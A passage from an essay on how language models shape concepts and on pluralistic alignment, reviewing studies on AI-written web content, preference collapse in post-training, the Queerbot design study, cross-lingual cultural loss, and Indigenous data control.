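*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how AI might also influence concepts. Writers with an AI assistant shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and elaborating on its suggestions. Somebody trying to describe an experience that has no name needs to search her memory, and a fluent suggestion could end that search too early. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether people later lost a distinction they used to draw, or found their own experience harder to explain. The evidence that models influence people is good for wording, fair for ideas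 and opinions, and missing for lasting changes in concepts.

Models could change the categories an institution uses without changing what anyone there believes. Detection software classified 21 percent of the peer reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared these with human reviews of the same papers and found that the AI-generated reviews focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. A benefits office that used a model to draft its decisions might similarly start applying the model's criteria for a good reason to quit a job, regardless of what its officials believed.

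### From published text to the next model

The third step is happening on a large scale. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined more than 5 million web pages from the Common Crawl archive. After correcting for detection software's errors, they estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English.

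Text produced with language models is most common on the least connected sites, which include personal pages and the sites of small businesses and local organizations. Its share there was 27.5 percent, compared with 11.6 percent on the most connected sites. This could matter for marginalized groups, whose members may be more likely to describe their lives on a personal page than on the website of a university or newspaper. But the estimates include accounts that people wrote themselves and had a model tidy up, and they don't show how much of the meaning came from the model.

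The effect of this text on later models is mostly conjecture. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write less like people and more like earlier models, but did not train any models to test this. "Model collapse" is the narrowing of a model's output when developers train it on text from earlier models. If rare material disappears first, concepts that few people write about would be among the earliest losses.

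The loop may not remove concepts altogether, because AI-generated pages join older pages in the archive without deleting them. A thousand new pages describing Diwali as a time of warmth and joy would leave the existing pages about Laxmi in place but reduce their share of the text, which matters mainly for default answers. The greater danger is that people stop writing the detailed pages. The loop may also be stronger in very small languages, where machine translations already make up part of Wikipedia and there is little other text to offset them.

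### When a model supplies the missing word

A model can also give people a concept that those around them lack, as long as it mentions the concept without being asked. A chatbot that did this could have given Carmita Wood the phrase "sexual harassment" to use on her unemployment benefits form.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, explored this possibility with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where same-sex marriage has been legal since 2019 but many families and strangers remain hostile. They first interviewed ten people. One woman had noticed her feelings for female classmates in elementary school but had no words for them until she found lesbian communities online. An asexual participant said that supportive comments were almost impossible to find outside such communities, and others said it was tiring to keep explaining themselves to people who wouldn't listen.

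The researchers then held workshops where eight people helped design a chatbot called Queerbot. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, before answering, retrieves relevant passages from a collection of gender theory, articles by local LGBTQ+ writers, and books, films and communities that participants recommended. Users can see and correct what it has recorded about them. Queerbot can ask questions to get to know the user, offer support, discuss an issue in depth, or help answer a hostile post.

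Eleven other people tried Queerbot in five group sessions. One described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny", and the chatbot introduced the word. The participant said this was like being given a topic to explore, which helped them work out a position. Several participants preferred the chatbot's longer descriptions of them to labels such as "bisexual". Queerbot also helped people explain themselves to others, which is the other half of the problem Fricker describes. One of the posts they practiced on came from a man whose fiancée had told him she was asexual, and who wondered if this was an excuse for not being attracted to him. A participant said the man needed both comfort and accurate information about asexuality.

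This is at best suggestive evidence of benefit. A design study can show what people want and how a tool might work, but Chen and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether Queerbot did better than an ordinary chatbot, a search engine or a conversation with a friend. Each session lasted less than two hours, and the researchers chose most of the posts. Nobody checked whether participants still used a new concept a month later. Seven of the 11 participants were students, and none was older than 31. The participant who heard "misogyny" may well have known the word already and needed only a reminder that it applied.

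The study also can't separate the model's contribution from the community's. Queerbot had good material to retrieve because LGBTQ+ people had already written it, so the design would help someone whose community already has the concept more than someone in Wood's position before Farley's group met. One participant found the chatbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people". Another warned that people still unsure of their identity can't be expected to check what a chatbot tells them, which is a serious problem because models sometimes invent theories and sources.

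Dong and Yakura measured a different kind of benefit. In their experiment, non-native speakers could work with the AI in their own language and have it translate the result into English. Among the groups that used AI, only those who invented their own metaphor and then worked this way scored better than unaided non-native writers on both variety and readers' ratings. A Korean writer could start from *gigomanjanghada* and end with an English sentence that conveys the whole idea, while someone writing in English from the start might have settled for "proud". The group was small (about 40 people), its members had chosen to use their own language, and their metaphors were about bad films and messy rooms.

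## What follows for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to serve people who disagree about what a good answer is. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model could do this:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.)
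- *Steerable pluralism*: the model takes on an outlook when asked, and represents it faithfully.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

Suppose a woman describes a boss like Carmita Wood's professor and asks a chatbot what is happening. An Overton pluralistic model would offer several readings, including sexual harassment. A steerable model, asked how a feminist labor organizer would see it, would answer as such an organizer might. If 60 percent of a population would call it harassment, a distributional model of that population would do so in about 60 percent of such conversations.

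All three definitions start from answers that people already give, but hermeneutical injustice can involve experiences that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. A model that matched New Yorkers in 1974 would never have said "sexual harassment". For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Wood's missing concept would not have qualified through a poll, though it might have through the evidence. Nobody could have asked a model to adopt the outlook by name. The problem is smaller for concepts that a group already uses, but a small group may never count as a significant swath. If a model matched the population, a concept that one person in a hundred uses would come up in one conversation in a hundred, which would help few of the people who need it.

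Developers' stated policies have a similar weakness. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI said its models should fairly describe significant views on contested topics, particularly those supported by reliable sources. This is close to Overton pluralism, but when a small group like Lin Farley's has only just named a concept, there may be no reliable source to support it yet. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity", which is a broader aim and harder to check.

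Pluralistic alignment also requires specifying whose views a model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how an average can mislead. In its example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second is far off for both groups, but its overall figure of 50 percent is correct. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, and only 29 specified both the kind of pluralism and whose answers counted. Four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, all for a population as a whole. They found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a minority, as Medina's work on plural publics suggests doing.

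### How each kind of lack does its damage

A missing word by itself defeats none of the three, because a model can paraphrase. The other ways of lacking a concept do different damage:

| The concept is | Range of reasonable answers | Requested outlook | Population's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | leaves it out | guesses | leaves it out |
| present but unused | leaves it out | can succeed | gives it too rarely, unless the prompt names the population |
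| distorted | includes a caricature | performs a caricature | can match the percentages and still misdescribe what people mean |

Distortion is the most troublesome problem for steerable pluralism because the model seems to comply. When asked to speak as a blind woman, it changes its answer, mentions blindness and sounds confident. An evaluator who checks only whether the answer changed, or who shares the outsiders' picture of blindness, will accept the distorted answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a related problem in models that make decisions for organizations. In one domain, models that followed the organization's values to very different degrees still made similarly accurate decisions, so an evaluator could not tell from the decisions alone which values a model was applying.

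Multiple-choice surveys can also hide distortion, because the people who write them supply the wording of every answer. A model can therefore predict how many autistic people will choose option B without being able to explain why anyone would.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) is more hopeful about a model's default answer. John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing who they would be in society, and critics doubt that anyone can fully forget their own position. Neuman points out that a language model has no class, race or childhood of its own to forget, but contains representations of many people's. Its default moral judgments might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere". He presents this as a hypothesis and warns that one moderate answer can conceal several clusters of incompatible judgments. It also seems to me that this view could only include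 standpoints from which people have written a lot. If a group's concepts are missing from the model, or present only in outsiders' versions, combining the standpoints it has won't supply them.

### How preference training narrows answers

Post-training can remove a concept from a model's default answers without removing it from the model. In the usual procedure, a second model learns to predict which answers annotators prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes "preference collapse", in which this training narrows a model's behavior even though the scores would support a wider range.

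The arithmetic is simple under the standard assumptions. For two possible answers, A and B,

new odds of A = old odds of A × (annotators' odds of preferring A)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say the original model gives A and B equally often, and 70 percent of annotators prefer A. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 70 percent of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.2, it gives A 98.6 percent of the time. The minority's preference was in the data, and the training procedure all but erased it.

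Real models do become narrower after post-training. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Japan, post-training raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.51 in a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, and from 0.40 to 0.55 in a version of Llama 2. Concentrated answers are a problem when people disagree, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8 percent of the question-and-country pairs in one global survey collection, no answer had more than 60 percent support.

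Multiple-choice surveys probably make the problem look worse than it is in conversation, because they force a model to pick one option. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports the argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with current methods, since longer answers typically include a few perspectives. That is a fair point about breadth, but it doesn't help a group whose perspective is never included.

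Post-training may also make models worse at adopting an unfamiliar outlook. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave models examples from an unfamiliar source, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons across three model families and raised it in 7. It lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons on tests of general ability, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples. Perhaps post-training makes some of their prior tendencies too strong for a few examples to override.

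Their remedy was to train the original models on varied data, much of it grouped by individual. They collected data from more than 40 sources and kept some of the sources for testing. On questions from the World Values Survey, these models predicted people's answers 2 to 4 percentage points more accurately than the ordinary post-trained versions. The gain is small, and the method doesn't train models to hold a conversation.

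### Annotators can rank only what the model offers

Preference training has an earlier weakness, because annotators usually choose among answers a model wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes faith-based answers, annotators can rarely choose one, and the data will contain little evidence that anyone wanted them.

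To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, such as traditional or secular outlooks, or a concern with security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But 21 leading models, answering the same prompts in English, almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. This may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary Llama response.

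When the researchers sampled four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time, averaged across models. They then asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". The figure rose to 60 percent. Models trained on choices among these more varied answers learned to favor whichever of the four values the researchers selected, and beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, training barely beat chance. (GPT-4o made the choices in this experiment, so it shows that such preferences become learnable and not that anyone's actual preferences were heard.)

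Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Good annotation is expensive, and they paid annotators 28 to 90 dollars an hour. Even at this scale, a group that made up one percent of the annotators would have about 36 people.

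Asking for varied answers works because, as Zhang and colleagues say, the models have already learned about the other values. It therefore suits concepts that a model has but doesn't use. If the model lacks a concept, none of the four answers will include it. Answers based on a distorted concept will be distorted too, so members of the marginalized group can only choose the least bad one. For them, the most useful part of the dataset may be the written reasons that accompany 44 percent of the comparisons, where annotators can say what all four answers missed.

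*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views in one answer. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarize their outputs. The single model uses less compute, but a community can no longer inspect or replace the part that represents its views.

### Explaining the concept in the prompt

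If a model lacks a concept, the quickest remedy is to explain it. The best-studied version of this is an experiment on Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no text online. Tanzer and colleagues put a 500-page grammar book in the prompt, and the model began to translate. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, took the book apart to see what the model had learned from. They gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations by their overlap with correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

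| In the prompt | Length in words, roughly | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentences with word-by-word glosses | 23,000 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations helped somewhat by themselves but added almost nothing once the model had the examples. Translation depends heavily on vocabulary, so this may not hold for a concept like *sunsum*. Still, an Akan speaker who wanted a model to use the word properly would probably do better to describe several situations where it applies, and some where it doesn't, than to rely on a definition.

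Current models are much better at this kind of learning. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) tested models on the unpublished problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Each problem contains a small sample of an unfamiliar language and asks the solver to work out its rules. The olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, which was above the gold medal threshold of 70 and would have placed it fourth among 255 students. Two entries that ran on modest hardware, of the kind a community organization might use, scored in the range of the bottom 5 percent.

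Small models can improve with training. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding good translations when the prompt contained dictionary entries, example sentences and sometimes grammar. On five languages absent from this training, its average score on a similar measure, scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.27, which is still poor. Ordinary training on correct translations worked better for the languages it covered, but it lowered the average for the other five to 0.09.

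New data can therefore fill one gap and leave a model worse elsewhere. It may still be the better choice for a single language. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on about 1,200 of the book's example sentences, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book when translating into Kalamang. But somebody has to collect those sentences first, and a linguist had spent years on that book.

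An explanation also has to come from someone who already has the concept, such as an Akan elder or an organization that runs its own chatbot, so this remedy would not have helped Wood.

### Training models to doubt what they are told

A model that accepts explanations will also accept false ones. In the CultureLens experiments, models often followed an invented custom over what they had learned. Arif and colleagues tried to correct this with further training. Training on answers about each country's customs improved the models' answers when the prompt named only the country, but when the prompt stated a false custom, Llama's share of fitting answers fell from 17 to 6 percent. Training on examples that corrected false customs solved that problem, but when the prompt stated a *true* custom, the share of fitting answers was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than before any training.

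That harm would fall on the people this remedy is supposed to protect. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims can dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. This would come close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Communities whose customs nobody has written about are especially exposed, because the model has nothing to check their members' accounts against.

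### Separate adapters for separate groups

Another approach gives different groups different parts of the model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that a single set of weights trained on conflicting values settles on a "diluted middle" that suits nobody. If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the average is 3, which no one chose. Their proof assumes a model that can represent only one cluster of answers. A language model can give both 1 and 5 a high probability, so the diluted middle is a risk but not inevitable.

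The system keeps the original weights unchanged and adds eight adapters, small sets of extra weights. At each layer, a router picks two of the eight based on the text and a description of the user, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". On questions from a global values survey, Llama 3.1 8B predicted people's answers correctly 50.5 percent of the time with these adapters, compared with 45.3 percent when all its weights were retrained together. For open-ended answers on Community Alignment data, GPT-4o as judge preferred the adapted version of another model, Qwen3, to the original in 78 percent of comparisons, compared with about 65 percent for systems with one shared set of weights.

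The adapters need the user's profile. Someone who hides her caste at work, or who hasn't told her family that she is a lesbian, may not want to tell a chatbot either. If the chatbot guesses, it may rely on stereotypes. A correct profile can also mislead, since a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand may disagree with most other people who fit that description. Adapters therefore suit a group that chooses to build and use its own better than a company that sorts its customers into groups.

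### Bringing languages closer together

Developers also try to make a model's internal states for different languages more alike, so that what it learned in English is available in Korean. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured how this affects answers that should be the same in every language, such as the percentage of water in the human body, and answers that should differ, such as the emergency number. They applied four alignment methods to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in six languages, using Global MMLU for shared knowledge and BLEnD for local knowledge. They removed the country from the BLEnD questions, so that only the language indicated which country was meant.

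All four methods improved the average score on shared knowledge and lowered it on local knowledge. One of the most effective methods raised the shared-knowledge score by 1.9 percentage points and lowered the local-knowledge score by 3.4. The models also became more likely to choose the British or American answer to a question in another language.

Han and colleagues call the loss cultural erasure, but much of it seems to be a change in which answers the model gives by default. A steering vector that pushed one of the models toward local answers recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially when they applied it in layers after the ones where the languages converge. They conclude that the models have permanently lost some cultural nuance, which goes beyond the evidence, because a better steering method might recover more. The measure is also biased. For questions in Spanish, the correct answer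 was the one from Spain, so a model that gave a Mexican user a Mexican answer would have lost a point.

### When a community does not want to be in the data

Most of these remedies assume that marginalized groups want models to have their concepts. Some groups don't, or want to set the terms on which models use them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In language technology, the best-known example of a group setting its own terms is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It collected about 300 hours of speech from its community, built its own Māori speech recognition, and licenses the data on terms meant to keep it under Māori control.

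Communities have a strong case for controlling how their stories and knowledge are used to train models. A community that lost land and language to outsiders has reason to doubt that a foreign company will use its stories well or share what it earns from them. Some knowledge is also meant only for certain people or occasions, and nobody can reliably remove a text from a model that has trained on it.

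When a community withholds its knowledge, a model can still learn from what missionaries, anthropologists and tourists wrote about the community. Without the community's own account, the model has only these outside accounts, so a gap in the data can become a distortion. By Fricker's definition, a silence that a community freely chooses is not a hermeneutical injustice, although one it chooses because outsiders have abused its trust may well be. If every public contains several voices, as Medina says, the leaders who decide to withhold a community's knowledge may not speak for its younger members, or for a woman whose complaint is about one of the leaders.

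A community could avoid part of this dilemma by keeping its texts in a separate collection that a chatbot searches before answering, much as Queerbot does with material by LGBTQ+ writers in Taiwan. The community could correct or withdraw the collection, and models tend to accept what they retrieve. But people who didn't use that chatbot would still get the outsiders' version. To keep the texts off a large company's servers, the community would also have to run the model itself. That model would probably be small, and small models have so far been much worse at learning from text in their prompts.
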